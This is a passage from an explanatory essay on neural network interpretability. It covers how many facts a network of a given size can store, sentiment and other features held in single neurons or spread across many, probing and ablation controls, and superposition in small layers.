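Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. They kept adding data until the total amount memorized stopped rising. On average, the limit was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision added only 9%. The size needed for the same 50 million bits depends heavily on the conditions:

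| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, 16-bit numbers (Morris and colleagues) | 3.51 | 14 million |
| Each fact seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 25 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 50 million |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 71 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times, with seven parts junk text to one part useful | 0.05 | 1 billion |

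The last row is extrapolated from the twentyfold loss that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to twofold. The minimum network size needed to store a set of facts therefore depends partly on training, and only the most favorable figure is close to a true limit.

A network below this size can still store some of the facts. With 10 million parameters and 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 40% of the million. If a small network has learned none of them, lack of storage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

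Counting bits can also overstate how large a network must be if the task follows a rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a prime. On random answers, their design stored 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorizing the training answers for the prime 113 would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks failed, but the first to succeed had slightly fewer parameters than that and also answered questions they hadn't seen in training, so they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers.

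### Tests that can clear the small size

A single working example shows that a small network can do the task, but proving that no setting of its weights would work is hard. Researchers can look for an example by setting the weights by hand, training the small network on only that task, or shrinking a large network that already does it.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest that combines the first two approaches. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. Two AI coding tools produced the first entries, which were trained networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several participants then reported that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, but later entrants got trained networks down to 62. Zarechnev and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, reached 57 in *MicroAdder* (2026).

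Networks can be even smaller when their weights are set by design. The contest page lists a perfect network with 10 parameters. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) describes an AI research agent that produced one with 5 parameters in October 2026. That network got all 10,010 test sums right with 1/160 of the 800 parameters supposedly needed.

These counts leave out fixed numbers in the design, so part of the solution is in the architecture. Even so, they show that we can conclude little from failed training. At 75 parameters, Zarechnev and Claude at first succeeded with about one seed in ten. They then changed the schedule of examples to include more sums with long chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, and all three seeds succeeded at 74 parameters. One method of sharing weights failed in a wider version of their network and worked in a narrower one. They called 36 to 40 parameters,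 the size of some hand-built networks, the "representational floor", but a hand-built network shows only that its size is enough, and the 10- and 5-parameter designs are far smaller.

We could apply this to the 500-cell review network by training a fresh copy only on labelled reviews. If it classifies new reviews well, a network of that size can compute sentiment. It may still lack the room to do so while also predicting spelling and grammar. Training it on both tasks together in a second run would help to show whether it has room for both.

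Distillation, in which engineers train a small network to match a larger one, offers a similar test. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that the simplest method is to have the large network write training text for the small one, while more complex methods use the large network's probabilities for possible next words. For sentiment, we could train a network of 500 cells to reproduce the activity of the large network's sentiment cell, a direct signal that the small network never gets from predicting characters. If it succeeds, 500 cells are enough for the task, although the original training might still never find those weights.

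Pruning removes weights or whole neurons from a trained network, usually with some further training to repair the damage. According to *Smaller Is Beautiful*, the chip company Nvidia combined pruning and distillation to cut the language model Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 4 billion parameters with nearly the same accuracy. That cut the number of parameters in half, while going from 4,000 cells to 500 would cut it 64-fold. A network can also lose a single capability with little change in its average score, so we would have to test sentiment itself.

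The pruned network also needs to be as narrow as the small one. If we set all but about 1.5% of the large review network's weights to zero, it would have about as many working parameters as the 500-cell network but would still be eight times as wide. Its success would show that this many parameters are enough for the task, but not whether 500 cells are enough.

If pruning or distillation fails, the cause may be the method rather than the network's size. Adler and Shavit say their bound limits how far any method can compress a network without losing accuracy. Shi and colleagues reply that this claim would require showing that the network's actual task meets the bound's assumptions.

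### What later small models can do

Engineers have in effect been running another test for years by building better small language models. If a later small model can do what once took a large one, earlier models of the same size weren't too small to have that capability. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated how quickly the necessary size falls. For each model, it estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores, then divided that number by the model's actual parameter count. This ratio doubled about every three months.

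Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months and adds that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion one from 2023 on the MMLU exam. These figures don't fit together well, because at that rate the required model size would shrink more than a hundredfold in just two years, not tenfold. The tenfold figure is safer because it comes from comparing real models and doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

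More extreme cases exist for narrower skills. Eden AI, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that VibeThinker-3B, released in June 2026 with 3 billion parameters, matched the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 on mathematics benchmarks. This shows that 3 billion parameters are enough for those scores, though not that the small model equals the larger one in general.

Later models usually differ from earlier ones in their data and training methods as well as their size. A later small model that does the task therefore shows that a network of that size is big enough, but it doesn't show why an earlier small model failed or whether that model would have succeeded with more of the same training.

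Li tested models on questions about obscure people, places and institutions, whose answers could not be worked out from general knowledge. Across 100 models with public weights and known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The trend in *Densing Law of LLMs* would have predicted 1.29. Larger models answered more of the questions correctly, whichever company made them and whenever they came out. Across 93 models, the logarithm of the number of parameters explained about 91% of the variation in scores.

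### When a minimum is the real reason

A proven minimum size for a task rarely explains why a real language model can't do it. The proofs mostly cover exact answers on every input, whole families of tasks, or texts far longer than the ones in the test. The clearest exceptions are networks with very few neurons or layers, where a proof or an exhaustive search can show whether the network could do the task at all. There is also strong evidence that a network's size limits how many facts it can know from a large collection of rare ones, but this evidence comes from measurement rather than proof, and the limit doesn't determine which facts the network knows.

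Sentiment doesn't look like either kind of exception. The 500-cell network would have about 1.3 million parameters, if parameter count grows with the square of the width. Even at the low rate that Song and Ye measured for small transformers, it could store about a million bits. A list of 2,000 opinion words, with 30 bits for each word's spelling and 4 for how positive or negative the word is, takes 68,000 bits, about 7% of that. The network needs many of those spellings anyway to predict the next character. Recognizing phrases such as "not bad" takes some extra computation, but XOR needs only two hidden neurons. Denk's 1,024-unit network also did worse on sentiment than his larger ones without losing it completely, which is evidence against a sharp minimum just above 500 cells. If 500 cells were too few, the more likely reason is that sentiment had to share them with everything else the network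 was learning to predict.

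## Looking for the feature in one neuron or in many

A neuron is dedicated to a feature if its activity mostly follows that feature. A feature is distributed if we can read it from many neurons together but not well from any one of them. A network of 500 neurons could represent sentiment well without having a neuron dedicated to it. A researcher who checks neurons one at a time can't distinguish a distributed feature from a missing one.

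### Many weak neurons can equal a strong one

Suppose a neuron's activity varies from review to review with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0.2 higher for positive reviews than for negative ones. The best rule is to call a review positive when the activity is above the midpoint between the two averages. That midpoint is 0.1 standard deviations from each average, so if the activity follows a normal distribution, the rule is right 54% of the time.

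Now add up the activities of 100 such neurons, all varying independently. The gap between the averages grows 100-fold, to 20. The standard deviation grows only tenfold, to 10, because independent variations partly cancel. The two kinds of review are now 2 standard deviations apart, and the same rule is right 84% of the time. For $n$ independent neurons that each separate the classes by $\delta$ standard deviations,

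$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number is less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. With $\delta = 0.2$:

| Neurons added up | Separation in standard deviations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 500 | 4.5 | 99% |

On a test of 400 reviews, 54% is within two standard errors of guessing, so someone testing neurons one at a time would dismiss most of these as useless. Adding them up helps much less if they are correlated. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, 100 neurons together would reach only 62%, and adding more would hardly help.

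A feature carried by one strong neuron and a feature spread over 100 weak ones can be the same layer described with different axes. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons, sentiment has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a review puts the layer at the point (2.6, 1.8). Neither neuron is dedicated to sentiment. If we turn the axes by 53 degrees, the first new coordinate is the review's sentiment, 3.0, and the second is its book topic with the sign reversed, −1.0. Turning the axes back restores the original numbers, so the rotation loses no information.

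The same works with 100 neurons. If one of them separates positive from negative reviews by 2 standard deviations and the other 99 carry only noise of the same size, we can rotate the axes so that the sentiment direction makes the same angle with all of them. Its overlap with each new axis is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so each new coordinate separates the reviews by 0.2 standard deviations. Each of the 100 neurons now classifies 54% of reviews correctly, where the original neuron classified 84%, and the best weighted sum over the layer still classifies 84% correctly. Shi and colleagues also conclude from such rotations that a neuron responding to several features doesn't prove that the layer has too few dimensions, because the features may still have directions at right angles.

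Rotating the recorded activities does not affect a classifier that weighs all of them, but it would affect the network itself, because the function that most networks apply to each neuron's sum gives different results after a rotation. Training may therefore favor features that line up with neurons. In an LSTM, gates multiply each cell's contents separately, which Radford and colleagues suggested may favor features that sit in single cells. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested whether the neuron axes are special in a language model. The 50 best neurons in a layer predicted the presence of compound words such as "social security" better than the 50 best of a set of random directions. It is therefore reasonable to search single neurons first and then combinations of them.

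### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron without looking for it. When they had few labelled examples, they got better results from a classifier whose training pushed most of its weights to zero. Such classifiers tend to do better when most of the inputs are irrelevant, so they checked which of the network's 4,096 units the classifier relied on most and found one that followed sentiment. On full-length film reviews from IMDB, a simple threshold on this neuron classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. From this small difference, they concluded that the neuron held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

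This conclusion doesn't follow. The small difference shows that the other 4,095 units add little to what the neuron provides, but they could still contain the same information a second time. To find out, someone has to take the neuron away and see what the others can do. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the published weights of the original network. They trained classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on everything but the sentiment neuron:

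| Test | All units | Neuron alone | All but the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Short film reviews | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

On all four tests, the other units together scored higher than the neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the neuron hinders classification on the Stanford treebank, but deleting it raised the score there by only 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of roughly 1,800. On the other three tests, deleting it lowered the score by between 0.5 and 0.7 points.

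They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the treebank, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most beat the sentiment neuron, which scored in the lower tail of the results. They then deleted units one at a time, starting with those with the highest weights in the full classifier. Accuracy fell to the sentiment neuron's level only when about 100 units were left.

The neuron is still remarkable, even though the claim that sentiment sits almost entirely in it is wrong. Matching it takes about 100 ordinary units. It is not an accident of one training run, since Donnelly and Roegiest trained the network again and found a strongly predictive neuron, with its sign reversed, as the chip company Nvidia had in its own reproduction. It also affects what the network writes. When Radford and colleagues held it at 1, the network generated mostly favorable reviews, and at −1 mostly complaints.

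Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron from the classifier's inputs but left it in place while the network read the text. Because the cells of an LSTM feed into one another, the test does not rule out that the other units picked up their sentiment information from the neuron by the end of a review. Holding the neuron at zero while the network reads, and then training a classifier on the other units, would settle this.

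A classifier could find sentiment in the larger network's layer almost as easily without the sentiment neuron, so having that neuron is not why the network "has" sentiment. Similarly, we can infer little about whether the 500-cell network represents sentiment from its lack of a sentiment cell. To compare the two networks, we would need the accuracy of a weighted sum over all 500 cells to set against the larger network's 91.8%, and Sutskever's remark doesn't include it. We can't estimate that accuracy from the random sets of 100 units, because those units took input from all 4,096 units as the network read, which the cells of a small network cannot do.

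### Searching from one neuron to the whole layer

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activity to predict a labelled property of the input. The search starts with probes that use one neuron each. The best neuron should be chosen on one set of reviews and scored on another, because some neurons will score well by luck. Even if none of the 500 neurons carried any information, the best of them would get about 58% of 400 reviews right, given that either high or low activity can count as predicting the label. On new reviews it would fall back to 50%.

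The timing of the recording also matters. Radford and colleagues used the activity after the last character, which depends heavily on how the text ends. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the treebank, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. When they averaged the activity over the whole sentence instead, accuracy was 88.03% on the original sentences and 89.13% with the extra word. A small network may keep sentiment for a shorter time than a large one, so a fair comparison needs both the final and the average activity.

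The next step is to train the probe on $k$ neurons and gradually raise $k$. There are about 255 billion ways to choose 5 neurons out of 500, so Gurnee and colleagues use a shortcut. They train a probe on 256 neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain, and repeat until one neuron is left. For small $k$, they also have a slower method that provably finds the best set. If accuracy is already near its maximum at $k = 1$, the layer has a neuron dedicated to the feature. If accuracy keeps rising as $k$ grows, the feature is distributed across many neurons.

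The phrase "social security" is an example of the second pattern. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in an early layer of a language model that respond to it, but each also responds to many unrelated phrases, which differ from neuron to neuron. When the researchers added the three neurons' activations together, the sum distinguished "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words they observed.

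A rising curve can also mean that the property is several features. A network might recognize a living female soccer player using three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. The three together would identify such players well, but no single one would. A small review network could have one cell for praise of a product's quality and another for complaints about delivery. If only one of these cells is active on any given review, the property is probably a set of narrower features. If the cells are active together, the test can't distinguish a combination of features from a single distributed one.

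Finally, we let the probe use the whole layer. A high score shows that a weighted sum can recover the feature, provided the probe passes the controls below. A low score is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the feature is not linearly readable where we looked (*Excess Separability*, 2026). Shi and colleagues give a case where a linear probe does badly although nearly all the information is present. In their case, a neuron's activity is $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Reading $f_1$ as $\max(0, h)$ gives the right answer unless both features are present. When $p$ is 5%, this reading accounts for about 95% of the variance of $f_1$. The best linear reading accounts for 50%, however rare the features are.

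A simple probe is a better starting point than a powerful one, because a powerful enough probe can compute any property that follows from the input. It would detect sentiment even in a layer that only preserved the words.

### Controls for a probe

Even a linear probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Radford and colleagues tested their network on 598,000 Yelp reviews and got 95.22% accuracy. A classifier that only weighed word counts, with no neural network, got 93.66%. A baseline like this shows how much of the accuracy comes from obvious words.

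A second control, also used for brief fine-tuning, is a 500-cell network with random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random weights. This happens because a random network's activity still depends on the words it is given, so only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained network counts.

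Hewitt and Liang proposed a third control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. For sentiment, we could flip a coin once for every word in the vocabulary and label each review with the flip for its last word. If the probe scores 85% on sentiment and 60% on the coin flips, its selectivity is 25 points. If it instead scores 82% on the coin flips, we can't tell whether it is reading the property we care about, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to be selective and nonlinear ones tend not to be.

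Selectivity can distinguish between representations that have similar accuracy. Hewitt and Liang compared a layer of ELMo, an early language model, with a random representation on naming each word's part of speech. The two had similar accuracy, but the ELMo layer had much higher selectivity.

Random labels also have a weakness, because accuracy on them depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy dropped substantially when researchers ran the random-label task on a random network instead of a trained one. A network that keeps a clear record of each word makes random labels easier to memorize. A larger network might keep a clearer record than a smaller one, and this strength would make it appear less selective. A comparison of the two sizes should therefore report the raw scores of both controls for both networks, not selectivity alone.

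### Does the network use the feature?

A probe can show that information is available in a layer without showing that the network uses it. The usual test for use is to remove the probe's direction from the layer's activity while the network runs and see whether the output changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test is unsound, because removing one direction usually doesn't remove the information.

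For example, suppose two neurons have the same activity $y$, which is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and our probe uses the first. Removing the probe's direction turns $(y, y)$ into $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second neuron without any loss. The output suffers if the rest of the network relied on the first neuron and doesn't change if it relied on the second. Either way, we haven't learned whether the network needs sentiment. Similarly, deleting the sentiment neuron from the 4,096-unit network leaves sentiment readable from the remaining units.

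Jiang found this in small networks trained to track the state of a sequence. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction lowered the network's accuracy on the task by nearly a third, but a new probe on the same layer was still right every time. In a network that tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, a new probe scored 0.988 after the removal, compared with 0.987 before.

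A better test takes out every direction from which the feature can be read:

1. Train a linear probe and remove its direction from the layer's activity.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance.
3. Run the network with all these directions removed and measure how much worse it does.
4. Remove the same number of random directions instead and compare the damage.

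With this method, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while random removals of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Under the old test, removing a single direction from Mamba, a pretrained model, had lowered its accuracy on the odd-or-even task by just 0.02%, but removing all the readable directions destroyed nearly all of it. The single direction had carried no more of the layer's variation than a random one, so removing it had barely changed anything. Jiang now disregards a single-direction result unless the direction carries at least three times as much variation as a random one.

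A removal test has failed if a new probe still succeeds afterwards, because the information is still there. It has also failed if removing random directions does as much damage as removing the chosen ones, because the test has then broken the network. This second problem is worse in narrow layers. In Jiang's bracket task, random removals started to hurt once they took out more than 32 of 128 dimensions, and a layer of 500 cells can lose far fewer dimensions than one of 4,096. The method also guarantees only that no *linear* probe succeeds, so a nonlinear trace of the feature could survive.

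Patching adds a feature instead of removing it. We could copy the activity along the sentiment direction from a happy review into the network while it processes an unhappy one, then check whether "I love it" becomes more likely than "I returned it". If it does, the rest of the network can respond to this direction, but it may not normally do so. Jiang cites earlier work in which such a change acted through an otherwise dormant pathway. Patching and removal together provide stronger evidence than either alone.

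### Possible results for the 500-cell network

Suppose a probe on an untrained 500-cell network gets 65% of new reviews right. The trained network might then give any of these results, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Best single cell | All 500 cells | Removing sentiment hurts more than random removal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 90% | yes | The small network has a sentiment cell after all |
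| 62% | 90% | yes | It represents and uses sentiment, spread over many cells |
| 62% | 90% | no | The information is there, but the network doesn't use it |
| 62% | 67% | no | Training added little that a linear probe can read |

The second and fourth rows have the same best cell, so a search for a sentiment neuron would fail in the same way for both. In the third row, a larger layer might not help, since the small network already holds the information. The fourth row would justify trying a nonlinear probe with the same controls, and then asking whether 500 cells leave enough room to represent sentiment.

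The large network needs the same measurements. A probe on 4,096 neurons has about eight times as many weights to fit as one on 500, which helps it both to find weak signals and to memorize labels. Training probes on random sets of 500 neurons from the large network as well would separate the effect of probe size from the effect of network size. The comparison also needs several training seeds for each network size, because a feature may be in one neuron in one run and spread over many in the next.

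### How dedicated neurons change with size

The number of neurons that share a feature can change as networks grow. In an early study from 2023, Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the pattern differed between features.

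Some features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. These included facts about people and some properties of the whole text, such as its programming language. Other features, such as parts of speech and compound words, looked much the same at every model size. For some very simple properties of the text, the smallest models came closest to having a dedicated neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues think that splitting explains part of this. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. The larger model's best single neuron for capital letters then scores worse, although the model represents such words in more detail. Splitting might also explain Denk's result for spam, where the best single unit of a 1,024-unit network outperformed the best one of a 4,096-unit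 network, but nobody has tested this.

A larger network can also depend less on any one neuron, even a dedicated neuron that is easy to find. Both the smallest and the largest of the seven models had a neuron that responded to French text. Fixing it at zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000.

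A newer study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), covers networks of up to 30 billion parameters and doesn't require anyone to name the features first. The researchers counted neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran pairs of language models of similar size on about 10 million tokens of the same text and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a match if each had its highest correlation with the other.

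The number of matched neurons $R$ grew with the total number of neurons $x$ according to

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7,$$

where $c$ depends on the models compared. With eight times as many neurons, a network would have 2.8 to 4.3 times as many matched ones, so their share would fall to between 35% and 54% of what it was. Vision models of up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend, so the growth isn't just a result of having more neurons to choose from.

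The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others did not. In one test, a matched neuron from a 6.9-billion-parameter model picked out JavaScript functions from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed functions and no wrong choices. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. In larger models, the matched neurons responded more to specialized text such as code and mathematics.

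Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by how much each one helps to lower the loss, and assume that the feature of rank $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Each feature gets an isolation score $s_r$, roughly the ratio between that feature's contribution to its best neuron and the contribution of all the other features mixed into it. A network with $N$ neurons has a total budget proportional to $N$ for these scores. Making a mixed feature cleaner helps a lot at first and then less and less, and the best way to spend the budget is

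$$s_r = \max\left(0,\ \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1\right),$$

where the cutoff rank $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4.

With $\beta = 2$ and a budget of exactly $N$, the cutoff is $r_0 = 1 + \sqrt{N}$, which is about 23 for a network of 500 neurons and 64 for one of 4,000. A feature of rank 40 has an isolation score of 0 in the smaller network. In the larger one its score is about 1.6, and it has a dedicated neuron in which it outweighs everything else. Despite its score of 0, the smaller network may still represent the feature in neurons that also represent other features, and a probe on the whole layer could find it there.

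The model assumes that a network allocates its limited capacity optimally, which Dravid and colleagues have not derived from how training works. Their count also leaves out features that networks share as directions over many neurons. It does show that larger networks have more and cleaner dedicated neurons, so it is risky to judge a small network by whether it has a dedicated neuron for a feature.

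### Defining a feature by the size of the network

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested defining a feature as a property of the input for which a sufficiently large network will reliably have a dedicated neuron. This definition has some appeal because it allows a small network to represent a feature without having a neuron for it, as long as some larger network would have one. The word "reliably" excludes neurons that appear by chance in a single training run. Sentiment meets this requirement, since separate training runs by three groups each produced a sentiment neuron.

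Göring, London and colleagues (2025) object in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that nobody knows when a network is sufficiently large. If no neuron appears for some property, one can always reply that the network was too small. The definition is circular as an explanation of the two review networks, because it attributes the sentiment neuron's appearance at 4,000 cells to the network being large enough, when the only evidence that it was large enough is that the neuron appeared.

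Splitting is a further difficulty for the definition. If a small network has a neuron for capital letters and a larger one replaces it with several narrower neurons, whether "capital letters" is a feature depends on how large a network we examine. The competition model of Dravid and colleagues fits the definition better, because every feature in it eventually gets a clean neuron as the network grows, although at any given size some features still lack one.

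Göring and colleagues note that the 2022 paper also uses a more practical definition, in which a feature is a direction in the layer's activity. This definition can be tested in a network of any size, but it is too broad by itself because a layer has infinitely many directions. Shi and colleagues cite a study of the texts to which random directions responded most strongly. These texts had a recognizable theme about as often as the texts for real neurons did. A direction therefore needs to pass tests on new inputs before it counts as a feature.

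A feature having its own dimension doesn't prove that the network has learned something useful, either. Göring and colleagues trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled ones, then measured how far each feature had a dimension to itself. In the last layer, the network trained on shuffled labels had the cleaner pattern, with a few features standing out and the rest near zero. Its error on new data was 6.4, compared with 0.0000002 for the network trained on correct labels.

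By the practical definition, sentiment is a feature of the 500-cell network if some direction over its cells indicates the sentiment of new reviews and the network's predictions get worse when that information is removed. Sentiment can meet this definition even if no single cell tracks it clearly enough for Sutskever to have noticed.

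## Measuring whether the feature has room

If even a probe on all 500 cells predicts sentiment poorly, the layer may have had too little room for it. The review network also has to represent spelling, punctuation, the kind of product and much else, and a layer of width $m$ has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. But features can share a layer if their directions overlap only a little, and a wide layer has far more than $m$ nearly perpendicular directions.

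### Random directions are almost perpendicular

Choose two directions of length 1 at random in $m$ dimensions, and turn the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then simply the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's $m$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/m$. The typical overlap (the root mean square) is therefore

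$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which is 0.71 in a plane, 0.045 at width 500 and 0.016 at width 4,000.

Large overlaps are also very rare in wide layers. Two random directions have an overlap outside the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs among $N$ directions, so the expected number of bad pairs is less than $N^2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. If this number is 1 or less, some choice of $N$ directions has no bad pair at all. That is the case whenever

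$$N \le e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

With a limit of 0.3 on the overlap, the formula guarantees about 77,000 directions at width 500. With a limit of 0.2, it guarantees only 148, fewer than the 500 perpendicular directions the layer already has. At width 4,000, it guarantees more than $10^{17}$ with the same 0.2 limit.

A careful arrangement is hardly better than a random one when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a short proof. Write the overlaps of $n$ directions in an $n \times n$ table, with 1s on the diagonal. The table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them differ from zero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all the squared overlaps, is smallest when those $m$ are equal, and then it is $n^2/m$. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining $n(n-1)$ entries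 gives

$$\text{mean squared overlap} \ge \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

For 10,000 features at width 256, the best possible arrangement has a typical overlap of 0.0617, against 0.0625 for random directions.

### Why sparse features can share a layer

When several features are active, each one disturbs the reading of the others. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $w_i$ of length 1, its reading is

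$$x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j),$$

and the sum is the crosstalk. With $E$ other features active at strength 1, each adds or subtracts about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Random additions and subtractions partly cancel, so the typical total is $\sqrt{E/m}$:

| Active features | Width 256 | Width 500 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

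The number of inactive features doesn't appear in this formula, which is why a layer can hold thousands of sparse features. But each inactive feature can still cause a false alarm. Suppose the next layer counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, and 50 of 10,000 features are active. At width 256, about 13% of the inactive features exceed this threshold, which produces about 1,300 false alarms per input alongside the 50 active features. At width 4,096, there is about one false alarm in every 33 inputs.

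### What a toy network keeps and what it drops

These calculations assume that every feature already has a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers trained very small networks to see which features would get one. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

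$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{T}h + b).$$

The column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. It has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The constants $b$ can be negative, which removes small amounts of crosstalk. Training minimizes the squared errors, each weighted by the importance $I_i$ of its feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

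Without the step that replaces negative values by zero, the loss depends on two competing terms:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\|w_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2.$$

The first term falls when the network represents another feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more than $m$ features never gives a lower total than representing $m$. Replacing negative values with zero reduces the error from overlap, because an inactive feature with a negative reading then gets the correct output, zero.

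Suppose a layer represents three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network correctly outputs 1, 0 and 0. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the layer looks the same as when none is active. The arrangement works only if the features are rarely active together.

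Importance matters as well as sparsity. Take again the neuron with activity $f_1 - f_2$, shared by two features that are each present with probability $p$. Its errors cost $p^2(1+I)$ if the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. Giving the neuron to the first feature and always answering "absent" for the second costs $pI$. Sharing is better if

$$I > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, the threshold for the second feature's importance is 0.053. When its importance rises from 0.052 to 0.054, the best solution changes from leaving the feature out to representing it at full length. The trained networks with two features and one neuron showed a similarly sharp boundary.

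Given five features of unequal importance, a two-dimensional layer had room for more of them when each was active less often. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

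### Sharing out the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They call this its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. Two features in opposite directions have capacity 1/2 each, and the features in a pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities can never add up to more than the width. If extra capacity always lowers the loss, the capacities in the best solution add up to exactly the width.

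Training then resembles dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. The marginal benefit of a feature is how fast the loss falls as its capacity increases. In the best allocation, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this shared value even when it starts from zero. It gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above the shared value as it reaches full capacity.

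Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The answer depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the features, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, which rises as features become sparser. For $k > 3$,

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

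with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The number $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the width.

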